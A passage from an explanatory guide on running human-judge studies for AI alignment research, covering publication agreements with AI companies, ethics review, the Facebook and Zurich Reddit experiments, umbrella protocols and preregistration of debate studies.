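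The two sides disagreed about how to describe the findings. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers appeared, but delayed it after Stroud and Tucker objected. The statement presented the studies as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone do little to cause harmful polarization. "The conclusions of these papers don't support all of those statements," Stroud said, as quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. The experiments made limited changes in the last months of an election campaign, when political opinions may be especially hard to shift.

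Several of the project's researchers defended its independence, telling the *Columbia Journalism Review* that Meta supplied virtually all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the research. Wagner said the same, so he was criticizing the power Meta held, whether or not Meta used it. Krause and colleagues accused academics of letting companies control how they coded their variables. Two of the project's researchers, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later strongly rejected that description in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data.

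The critics' rejoinder, *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, argues that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers make their findings hard for others to replicate. In the study of like-minded sources, for instance, Facebook's software predicted which users were conservative and which were liberal. The rejoinder also objects that, while the researchers were collecting data, Meta made "break glass" changes to its algorithm that were meant to reduce polarization. None of the original papers explicitly mentioned these changes. If the critics are right, even complete control over the text of their papers would not have ensured that the researchers knew exactly what they were measuring. A team that studies a company's AI model runs the same risk if the company can change the model without telling the team.

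### Limits on publication inside AI companies

AI companies have become more cautious about what their own staff publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince more people before they could publish. DeepMind said it was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

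Such a delay can protect a commercial lead without hiding anything permanently. The objection is stronger when the company decides whether to publish a paper based on its findings. Citing four people familiar with the matter, *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, wrote in a parting message that the team felt a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. The company replied that its economists do rigorous work that helps the public understand both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. Outsiders have not seen the unpublished work, so they cannot judge whether OpenAI held back good studies or weak ones.

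Both reports are about employees, who have less freedom to publish than outside academics do. A scientist who becomes a temporary employee to get better data may therefore have to accept the company's publication rules. Rules on talking to outsiders can also matter. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The company said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers disputed its account and accused it of putting its interests before safety.

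### What outside evaluators have negotiated

The clearest recent examples of publication terms come from organizations that assess AI companies' models and safety practices. Most of their work does not involve experiments on people, but it raises the same questions about drafts, confidential information and unwelcome findings.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has been unusually open about its publication terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR reported that the review had not changed any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding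 held this time, but it would have been much less useful if the evaluation had found something that OpenAI badly wanted to keep quiet.

Anthropic offered stronger terms that autumn. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. It explained that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

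METR also secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. It described these terms at the top of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). The terms allowed METR to publish a disagreement with Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

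A second METR report, published the same day, showed how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of that evidence for themselves.

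Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of December 4, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. The letter accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

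Byrne's proposal resembles the first tier of Social Science One, in which a few trusted people see what the public cannot. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar idea for uplift studies, in which different readers would get different levels of detail. In a study of human judges, a lab might publish how often the judges chose the wrong answer and let a few outside scientists read the debates that misled them. Those scientists could check the analysis without dangerous or secret material being made public.

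In November 2026, OpenAI set out its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A right to request a delay is better than a right to impose one, provided the assessor can refuse without losing access.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Anthropic partly answered this objection in October by giving up its veto. But an evaluator with a firm right to publish one report may still soften it in the hope of being invited to write the next. A university team that has finished collecting data is in a safer position, at least if it does not need the same company for its next study.

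### A worked clause

A team planning a study of human judges could start from a clause like this one:

> The researchers will send the company the full manuscript before they make it public. The company has 30 days to respond. It may comment on anything, and the researchers will decide which comments to accept. It may require them to remove only (a) personal information, (b) details that would help someone carry out an attack, and (c) trade secrets that the company listed in writing before the study began. It may not remove the study's hypotheses, methods, number of participants or main results. It may not otherwise delay or prevent publication. If it does not respond within 30 days, the researchers may publish. The paper will state what kind of material the company removed, for which of the three reasons, and whether any conclusion depends on it.

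The fixed period prevents the company from stopping a paper by never finishing its review. Thirty days may be too short to repair a serious security flaw, so the parties could allow one extension of, say, 60 days for that purpose. They should set the extension's length in advance, because "as long as necessary" would again let the company delay the paper indefinitely.

Listing the reasons prevents the company from deciding later that an embarrassing result is confidential. This is also why it must name its trade secrets before the study begins. Anthropic's redactions of the METR report show how much a company may want to remove when commercial sensitivity is an accepted reason. The protected items are there so that a published paper still contains enough for a reader to judge it. Some dangerous studies will need an exception for parts of their methods, and an outside expert could approve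 it under a confidentiality agreement. The same expert could settle disputes about whether a passage falls under one of the three reasons.

Giving up the veto prevents the company from publishing only the studies it likes. The researchers could also leave a disappointing result unpublished, so they must make a commitment too, such as promising to publish the main results within a year of finishing data collection, whatever they find.

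The public note prevents readers from mistaking a partial account for a complete one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that, except where noted, none of the companies had further redacted information important to the conclusions. A note on the company's role should appear even when the company has removed nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *Industry influence in high-profile social media research*, found that about half of the social media papers they examined in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals had disclosable ties to platform companies, and most of those papers did not disclose them.

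This clause would not have prevented the late data at Social Science One or the arguments over Meta's publicity. To prevent such problems, the agreement also needs a date for the company to deliver the data or the model, a duty to report any changes it makes during the study, and a promise not to publicize the results before the paper is out. If there will be several papers, the researchers should choose the order of publication. A company that finds these terms unacceptable will probably refuse them during the negotiations, when the team can still switch to a public model and has not yet recruited anyone.

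## Getting ethics review while the design is still changing

Once the publication terms are settled, the team needs an ethics committee's permission to run the study. The committee normally approves one design, described in a document called a protocol. WCG, a company that reviews studies for a fee, explains that under US rules researchers may not change approved research until the committee, known as an institutional review board (IRB), agrees, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants. Changes are common even in medicine, and Rush and Eldh (2024), in *IRB Review of Changes to Previously Approved Research*, expect most studies of people to need some planned revision. But a lab that is still working out the rules of a debate may want to change both the instructions and the model in the same week. Asking the committee every time would leave the lab waiting for much of the project,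 while making changes without asking would break the terms on which the committee let it recruit people.

Many low-risk studies qualify for a lighter ethics review that leaves room for design changes, and a committee can also approve a range of designs in advance. The options open to a team depend on what the study involves, who runs it and who reviews it.

### Does the study involve human subjects?

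The main US rules are known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. Their current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, and then uses or analyzes it. They are also a human subject if a researcher uses their identifiable private information.

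A study that measures how often 200 judges spot the lying debater clearly meets both definitions, because the judges' answers are the data and the team wants to learn something about people in general. A pilot with recruited judges usually counts too, because the definition of research includes development and testing.

A session in which the team's own members debate each other to see whether the software works is harder to classify, and few committees would want to review it. This becomes a problem if the session goes well and the team wants to report it. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) corrects the common belief that only published research needs review, explaining that the purpose of the work matters whether or not it leads to a paper. It also reports that universities treat late requests differently. The University of Michigan lets people apply retroactively to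 use data from a class assignment, while Winthrop University does not approve research retroactively and may make them collect the data again. A team that might want to publish its early trials should therefore ask about review before the first one.

Another problem with trials among colleagues, according to Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is that employees may feel unable to refuse an invitation from people at their own company. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) also describes how companies sometimes avoid ethics review by presenting an experiment as product improvement rather than research aimed at general knowledge. That description is reasonable for a test of which of two button colors gets more clicks, but much less convincing for a study of whether people can supervise AI systems, especially if the team hopes to publish it.

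### Are paid annotators participants?

Many alignment projects pay annotators, often through online marketplaces, to label or rate material. A company might pay a hundred of them to choose the better answer from each of many pairs of chatbot answers, then train the chatbot on their choices. Researchers disagree about whether these annotators are human subjects or just workers.

In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) use the word "about" in the federal definition of a human subject to decide which crowdworkers qualify. If researchers randomly assign annotators to two ways of writing quiz questions to see which produces better ones, the data are about the annotators' performance, so the annotators are human subjects. When annotators mark the nouns and verbs in a sentence, the information comes from them but is about the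 sentence. Researchers on small projects often do this sort of labeling themselves, and nobody considers them human subjects when they do. Kaushik and colleagues argue that hiring someone else for the task does not make it human subjects research, because by that reasoning every research assistant would be a human subject.

IRBs disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which asking students about cafeteria menus may not count. At Loyola University, a project counts if it involves interacting with people through methods such as surveys and the researchers will publish the data.

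Shmueli and colleagues doubt that the line is so easy to draw. Someone who labels hate speech may reveal her politics, and someone who writes a story for a dataset may reveal more. Even marking nouns and verbs gives researchers some information about the worker, because they can see on Mechanical Turk how long each task took. Shmueli and colleagues call the question a gray area, though Kaushik and colleagues count them among those who would treat all such workers as human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues also warn that reviewing everything could have a chilling effect on university researchers and put them at a disadvantage to those in companies.

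Kaushik and colleagues' distinction is a good guide, but a team has to apply it again whenever it finds a new use for its data. Suppose the company later reuses the hundred annotators' choices to study whether people prefer confident answers even when the answers are wrong. The annotators would then be the subjects of a study that nobody told them about, even though the data is the same.

This also creates a loophole. One team can collect data from annotators, remove their names and release it without studying the annotators themselves. A second team can then use the data to study the annotators without contacting them. It may be that neither team needs ethics review, although a single team doing both would. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of researchers who trained a model on public datasets to predict which annotator had written a text. Removing the names protects the annotators'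 privacy, but no committee has checked how the first team treated them. Kaushik and colleagues want the federal definition to cover researchers who release such data as well as those who analyze it.

Conferences have started asking about annotators as well as participants. McKee cites a checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics that treated "human annotators" and "human subjects" as separate groups. The current version, published by ACL Rolling Review, puts both under one heading, and authors who used either must state whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. They can answer no if they give a reason. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklist has appeared with the paper since 2025, so readers can see the answers too.

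An alignment team can avoid most of the difficulty by treating people as participants from the start if it might later study their judgment. This requires little more than a consent form and an early question to the IRB. Getting consent from a hundred annotators a year later is much harder, particularly if the team knows them only by an account number.

### Do the rules bind the organization?

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a study of debate that a company pays for itself. But Shmueli and colleagues note that virtually all US universities apply the rule to their research on people, whoever funds it. The same experiment may therefore need review at a university but not at a company.

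State law can go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research on people, whoever funds it. A company that takes a federal grant for a study also has to follow the rule for that study.

A company that is free to skip ethics review may still need it to publish or to work with a university. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes the policy of the publisher Springer, which requires authors who study people to state that an ethics committee approved the work or found it exempt. A committee can't give advance approval to a finished study, so a company that decides to publish only after seeing the results may have no good place to publish them. Any university partner will probably need a committee's decision before its staff can take part, although which partner should hold the approval depends on who runs the study.

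### Exempt, expedited or full review

Exempt research is low-risk research that falls into a category listed in the rules. Surveys, interviews and educational tests can qualify. So can benign behavioral interventions, if the participants are adults who agree beforehand. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects*, a university copy of the rules, defines these interventions as brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting ill effects, with nothing that participants should find offensive or embarrassing. Its examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions. Reading a twenty-minute debate about melting icebergs and choosing a winner would clearly fit this description.

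A study of debate always involves false statements, but these alone do not make it deceptive for the purposes of ethics review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule*, the concern is with misleading participants about the nature or purpose of the research. Judges are not misled in this way if they know that two AI systems are arguing and that one of them is defending a wrong answer. The team would mislead them by saying that the debaters are human experts. Such a study can still be exempt, but only if participants agree in advance to being misled.

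The exemption also depends on how the team stores the data, and is easiest to get when nobody can readily tell who gave which answer. Shmueli and colleagues point out that data stored with Mechanical Turk worker IDs does not meet this standard, because each ID links to the worker's name, email address and bank account. A web search for the ID could also turn up the person's Amazon reviews. The team can replace each ID with a random code and keep no record of which code belongs to whom.

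Researchers cannot declare their own study exempt. Shmueli and colleagues explain that the IRB, or an official the institution has named, makes that decision. The team still has to apply, but Kaushik and colleagues say this usually takes less work and less time than a review by the full committee. Because exempt research falls outside most of the Common Rule, the federal requirement to get every change approved in advance does not apply. A team can therefore keep rewriting its instructions as long as the study stays within the exempt category. Some universities have stricter rules, so the team should ask which changes it must report.

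Studies that are not exempt can often get expedited review, in which one or more experienced IRB members decide without a full committee meeting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) allows this for certain kinds of research with no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to research an IRB has already approved. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests.

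Full review is for everything else. A debate study might need it if the judges had to read about violence or abuse. People who design such tasks can easily underestimate the strain. Most people would consider broadcast news fairly ordinary, but Shmueli and colleagues describe annotators who reported intense irritation and nightmares about the task of annotating it. Their employer, the Linguistic Data Consortium, arranged activities to relieve the stress.

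A team should ask its IRB how long recent social and behavioral studies took on each review route. An average that includes drug trials will not help it plan. Another university's figures may not help much either. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites a series of studies that found large differences in how IRBs decide. While it waits, the team can build the software and test it on simulated judges.

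### Who reviews the study

If a university researcher is involved, the university's IRB is the obvious choice. It costs the team little and has no stake in the company's success. But its members may know very little about language models, even if they know a lot about surveys. McKee suggests also asking researchers outside the team for informal comments, since they are more likely to know how current models behave. They might warn the committee that a model which is polite in testing can become abusive after a long argument.

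A company without a university partner can pay an independent board such as WCG to review its research. If the Common Rule covers the research and does not exempt it, the company and the board must put their arrangement in writing, including who is responsible for what. An independent board has more distance from the study than the company's own staff do. But it depends on customers who can go elsewhere, which gives it a reason to be quick and perhaps lenient.

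Some companies have set up their own review panels. McKee lists Microsoft Research's ethics review program, which began in 2013, and a Google DeepMind review committee set up in 2019. An internal panel can meet at short notice and look at an unreleased model without a confidentiality agreement, but it is less independent. McKee thinks reviewers should have no link to the research and nothing to gain from its results, which is hard to achieve if they all hold the company's shares. Outside members help, especially if they can stop a study and the company publishes how often they do.

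In the United Kingdom, no general law requires ethics review for ordinary social and behavioral research. Universities require it of their own staff, and public funders commonly make it a condition of a grant. Researchers apply to a university research ethics committee, which usually has a shorter procedure for low-risk studies. Studies that recruit patients through the National Health Service go to one of its committees. A private company studying healthy adults can often proceed without committee review, but it still has to follow data protection law. If a study is exempt from review in the United States, a British partner's university may still want its own committee to look at it.

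### How many AI papers report a review

McKee tried to find out how often AI researchers get ethics review for their studies. He used a language model to screen 9,556 papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. Software split each paper into short sections, and the model checked whether each section described collecting new data from people, then used its answers to classify the whole paper. It identified 838 papers (about 9%) that described collecting such data, and searched them for any mention of ethics review, consent and payment.

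| Share of papers with new human data that reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% |
| Informed consent | 43.8% | 2.6% |
| Payment of participants | 33.6% | 19.5% |

These figures do not show how many studies went ahead without review. Some researchers will have had approval without mentioning it, particularly at a conference that did not ask about it. McKee also counted annotators as participants, so the total includes labeling projects that many IRBs would not consider human-subjects research.

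The model may also have made mistakes. McKee removed a small number of false positives after spot checks, a less thorough check than a full comparison with human readers. More recent work suggests that the general approach is sound. In *Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the best model matched an agreed set of answers about as well as individual human readers matched each other, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.59 for the humans on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But that study used a newer model and different questions, and neither score is high.

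Hawkins and Mittelstadt checked papers by hand and got a much lower figure for NeurIPS. Of the 48 papers from 2021 that used crowdsourced workers, 9 (19%) reported ethics review. Most of the difference probably comes from which papers they counted. Many of theirs used paid workers to rate a model's output, whereas McKee's search covered all kinds of studies with people. Among NeurIPS papers that studied people's behavior, 10 of 22 reported a review, which is close to McKee's figure. In psychology journals, the share for such studies was 73%. Alignment studies of human judgment belong with this behavioral work, so the relevant gap for them is between roughly half of papers at NeurIPS and three quarters in psychology journals. This gap is real but much smaller than the AAAI figure suggests.

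In 2021, NeurIPS began using a checklist to ask authors about ethics review and participant pay. The share of crowdsourcing papers that reported pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that reported ethics review went from 18% to 19%. One possible reason is that authors can look up what they paid after a study is over, but can't get the study reviewed then. If so, checklists at the end of a project will do little for participants unless researchers know about them at the beginning.

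### Two experiments without consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote very slightly gloomier ones. When researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the study in 2014, many users were angry that nobody had asked their permission.

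The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. McKee recounts that the policy mentioned using people's information for internal operations, including "research." *Forbes* reported that Facebook added that word four months after the experiment. Even if it had been there all along, nobody would learn from a general term in a long policy that a company may try to alter their mood.

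Cornell decided that its IRB did not need to review Facebook's experiment on more than half a million people, because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. Facebook, as a private company, was not bound by the Common Rule. Each reason was defensible on its own, but together they meant that no independent committee reviewed the experiment. The journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern.

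Facebook could have asked for consent. An IRB may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the study is not practicable without the waiver (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Facebook would have struggled to meet the last condition. The 2020 election studies altered the feeds of users who had agreed to take part, without telling them exactly what would change. The studies still worked, although the volunteers may have differed from other users, which would make the results less general.

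In October 2014, Facebook announced that a panel of its senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would review studies of particular groups or of deeply personal subjects such as mental health. This was a clear improvement because the panel would see a study before it began, but all its members worked for Facebook. The company could also have avoided another scandal by not publishing its experiments, which would have left users no better protected and everyone else less informed.

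The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit shows how a study can go wrong even after an ethics committee has seen it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people ask others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a model to infer the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts and tailor the argument to them. The forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only when the moderators revealed it in April 2025.

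In defense of their work, the researchers said that a realistic test required secrecy because people would not react naturally if they knew they were talking to an AI. They argued that the public needed to know how well AI can manipulate people online, since others could already be using it that way. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure none was harmful.

The first of these arguments is the strongest, because an experiment in which everyone expects an AI to try to persuade them would measure something different. But it only helps to show that the study was impracticable with consent, not that the secrecy respected the forum's users, who had come to discuss sincere and sometimes painful opinions with other people. OpenAI had also used a less intrusive method to test its models' persuasiveness, having them answer old posts from the same forum and paying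 people to rate the answers. This is a weaker test because the raters are not the people who hold the opinion, but it doesn't require deceiving anyone about whether a stranger was raped.

According to the university, its ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators said the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The switch meant that a stranger's program was now going through users' old posts to find out what might persuade them, though someone used to software might see it as just a change of prompt.

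Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university said it would make its reviews stricter and consult online communities before such studies in future. Users lost some trust, and the experiment produced no finished paper. A committee could have prevented most of this if it had had the power to refuse approval and a rule about which changes it needed to see.

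### An umbrella protocol for a study of debate

An umbrella protocol is one application that covers a series of related experiments within stated limits. Kaushik and colleagues similarly want IRBs to look at related studies together, but their aim is to stop researchers from avoiding review by splitting a project into parts. This requires researchers to describe in advance what data they will collect and which questions they might ask of it. Kaushik and colleagues recognize that this is difficult in machine learning, where questions often come up after the data has been collected, and suggest that teams work out with the IRB which changes would need further review.

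Suppose a team wants to find rules of debate that help people identify the honest side. It expects to run up to eight trials in six months, and does not yet know which models or instructions it will use. It could agree on these limits with its committee:

| Part of the study | The team may change this itself | The team needs an amendment first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model that passes a safety check | A model without its usual safety filters |
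| Prompt | The length, order and style of the arguments | Threats, flattery or arguments tailored to the judge |
| Topic | Physics puzzles, short stories, little-known technology | Medicine, politics, violence or other distressing content |
| Sample | Up to 150 people in a trial and 1,200 in all | Any more than this |
| Participants | Adults from one named recruitment platform | Children, patients or the company's own employees |
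| Information for judges | Clearer wording of the same facts | Any deception, such as calling the AI debaters human |

Within these limits, the team can change the instructions or the model without contacting the committee each time. It keeps a dated list of the changes and sends it to the committee each month. The list covers only changes to what participants experience, since changes to the analysis belong in the preregistration. If a participant reports serious distress, the team stops recruiting until the committee has reviewed the case.

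A change of model needs the most care, because the team may not know how the new one behaves. Before any participant reads its debates, two people from outside the team could split 300 samples between them. This is tedious, but at five minutes a debate it takes 25 hours, which two people can finish in two days. If they find nothing abusive or dangerous, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 clean debates only about one time in twenty. In a trial of 150 people, each reading one debate, a 1% rate would still expose one or two to something harmful, so participants also need an easy way to stop and report it.

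The limit on the sample lets the committee weigh the total burden on participants. Without one, a team could keep running small trials for years under an approval meant for a short project. The limit also has to leave enough participants for the final study. If the team uses 900 of 1,200 people to find a good design, it will have only 300 left to test it, and will need an amendment just when it is ready to begin.

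The table lists personalized arguments explicitly because of the Zurich experiment. A protocol that allowed "changes to the prompt" would have permitted the change that the Zurich committee most needed to see. The person who writes the limits should consider how a change affects the participant, even if it looks small in the code.

Some researchers and committee members will feel that any approval of this kind weakens protection. A committee cannot judge a debate that nobody has written yet. The team itself decides whether a change is within the limits, and it has an incentive to decide that it is when a deadline is near. Changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, a team might add a puzzle about a new technology and switch to a much more persuasive model, which might then use the puzzle to convince people that a product in their home is poisoning them.

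These are good reasons to keep the limits narrow, and for some studies they are decisive. A team that wants to test AI persuasion on people's religious beliefs should submit each version separately. For a study of physics puzzles, though, separate reviews probably don't protect anyone better. A committee will probably not read its fifteenth request to reword an instruction very closely, and a request for a riskier change may arrive in the same pile. A team tired of waiting may also stop asking for approval. An umbrella protocol lets the committee concentrate on the few changes that could hurt someone.

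The committee can also start by approving only the first two trials, with 150 people in each, and read a random sample of the debates before allowing the rest. If the team has kept to the limits and no participant has come to harm, the committee has better evidence for extending the approval than the application alone could have provided. If the team has stretched the meaning of "style" to include flattery, the committee can go back to reviewing every change.

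## Preregistering a study that began with rapid trial and error

An umbrella protocol lets a team keep changing its design without putting participants at risk. But the more versions the team tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Preregistration can deal with this problem if the team registers its plan after settling on a design and before seeing the final results. Registering on the first day would commit the team to a design it expects to discard, and a plan registered after the final results are known is worthless.

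### How a useless method can look effective

Suppose a team tries ten formats of debate, none of which helps judges, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one format looks effective is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten formats share a control group, the tests are not independent and the chance is somewhat lower, though still far above 5%.

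The winning format will also look better than it is. Say 50 judges try each format and have an even chance of picking the honest debater. The best of the ten formats will score about 61% on average, by luck. If the team tests that format on 50 new judges, accuracy will fall to around 50%. Pooling the old and new results would give about 55%, so half of the lucky gain would remain in the final result.

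Even with a single format, a team can raise its risk of a false positive by checking the results repeatedly. Suppose it plans to recruit 500 judges, runs a test after every 100, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. If debate has no effect, the team still has about a 14% chance of reporting one. This is lower than the 23% chance with five independent tests because each check includes all the earlier data.

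The cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of a study a team can try on them, but trying another prompt on a model costs almost nothing. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a suggested number. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the effect was general. A debate study has the same weakness even though its judges are human, because a team can generate thousands of debates and choose which ones people will read.

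### From pilots to a registered test

Machine-learning researchers already have a safeguard of this kind. They train a model on one set of data, use a second set to choose between versions, and keep a third, the test set, for a single check at the end. In a study of people, the new participants serve the same purpose as the test set.

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues propose registering a machine-learning project in two steps. Before training, researchers record their question, their data and how they will measure success. Before using the test set, they add the details of the finished model and report any changes. The first step stops them from switching to an easier question without saying so. In an earlier study that the paper describes, a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least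 ten reposts, mainly because very few posts do. It explained only about 35% of the variation when the task was to predict the number of reposts.

A team studying debate could adapt the two steps as follows:

1. Before the pilots, register the question and the main measure, such as how often judges pick the honest debater.
2. Change the format freely during the pilots, within the limits of the ethics approval. Keep a list of every version and label all the results exploratory.
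3. Choose the winning format and freeze it, including the instructions, the prompts, the model settings and the method of selecting debates.
4. Register the frozen design, the number of participants, the rules for excluding anyone, and the exact analysis.
5. Run the study on people who took part in none of the pilots, and report the registered analysis first, whatever the outcome.

The second registration should include the history of the pilots. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. There is nothing wrong with trying fifteen prompts, but readers need to know about it because the one chosen may have done best by luck. Websites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted date the record and can keep it private until the paper comes out, so a lab doesn't have to reveal its plans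 to competitors.

Researchers also have to state in the registration which result matters most. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) registered one main hypothesis, that a bias in a debate pushes human judges toward the side it favors. Its secondary hypotheses covered four biases separately, including a weakness for jargon and one for long-windedness. The plan was for 400 people to judge one debate each. Without a registered main hypothesis, the researchers could have presented whichever of the four biases looked strongest as the main result. With four independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would be significant about 19% of the time even if none of the biases had an effect.

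Other researchers have kept selection separate from testing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a selection tournament and four experiments, the first of which used the tournament's results. The researchers registered the tournament and each experiment before collecting the data, and reported where they departed from their plans.

Pilots can also reveal practical problems that the registration should cover. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants who were supposed to talk to another person were given an AI instead because the software found them no partner within three minutes. Nearly half of the decision-makers in the AI condition, 66 of 141, had been switched this way. People who arrive when few others are online may differ from the rest, so a registration should state the waiting time and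 how the analysis will treat those who were switched.

### Changing the plan after registration

Researchers can still change a registered plan. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) considers changes acceptable if researchers report and explain them. Each change should go into a dated amendment, with the old version still available. The most important fact about a change is whether anyone on the team had seen the results when the team made it.

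| What happens | What the team records | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Several participants misread a button, so the team relabels it | The old and new labels, and the date | The main result is still confirmatory if nobody has compared the groups |
| Accuracy shows no effect, so the team looks at judges' confidence instead | Both results, and which one it planned | The accuracy result is confirmatory, and the confidence result is exploratory |
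| Someone compares the groups halfway through without having planned to | The date, and what they saw | The original error rate may no longer hold |

A team can plan to check its results early. The 500-judge study could keep its five checks if it used a threshold of about 0.016 for each, which would bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. A simpler plan is to check once, halfway through, and stop only if the p-value is below 0.005. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.) The final threshold can then be 0.048, only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05. The team should register the timing and thresholds of its checks. Studies that stop early still tend to exaggerate the effect.

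A team can check for technical problems while a study runs without raising the false-positive rate, because it can do so without seeing which group is doing better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends tracking dropout, suspiciously fast answers and duplicate IP addresses, with limits set beforehand for pausing the study.

A model may disappear between registration and the last participant. Instead of registering only a model's name, the team can register a rule for choosing and replacing it:

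> The debaters will be the newest model from the named company that has a dated snapshot and scores at least 80% on our test of debating skill. We will choose the model on the day before recruitment begins and add the snapshot's full name to the registration that day. If the company withdraws it, we will pause, choose a replacement by the same rule, and continue assigning new participants to every group at random. We will report the main comparison for each model separately and for both together. If no model passes, we will stop and report the data we have. We will never use judges' verdicts to choose a model.

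The last sentence prevents the team from switching to whichever model gives the result they want. Random assignment continues after the switch, so comparing groups within each period is still fair, but the combined result is an average over two models. Adding the snapshot's name also meets Vaccaro's requirement that researchers record the exact model version before collecting data. Medicine has a precedent in SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for planning clinical trials of AI that includes planning for model updates.

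### Review before the results

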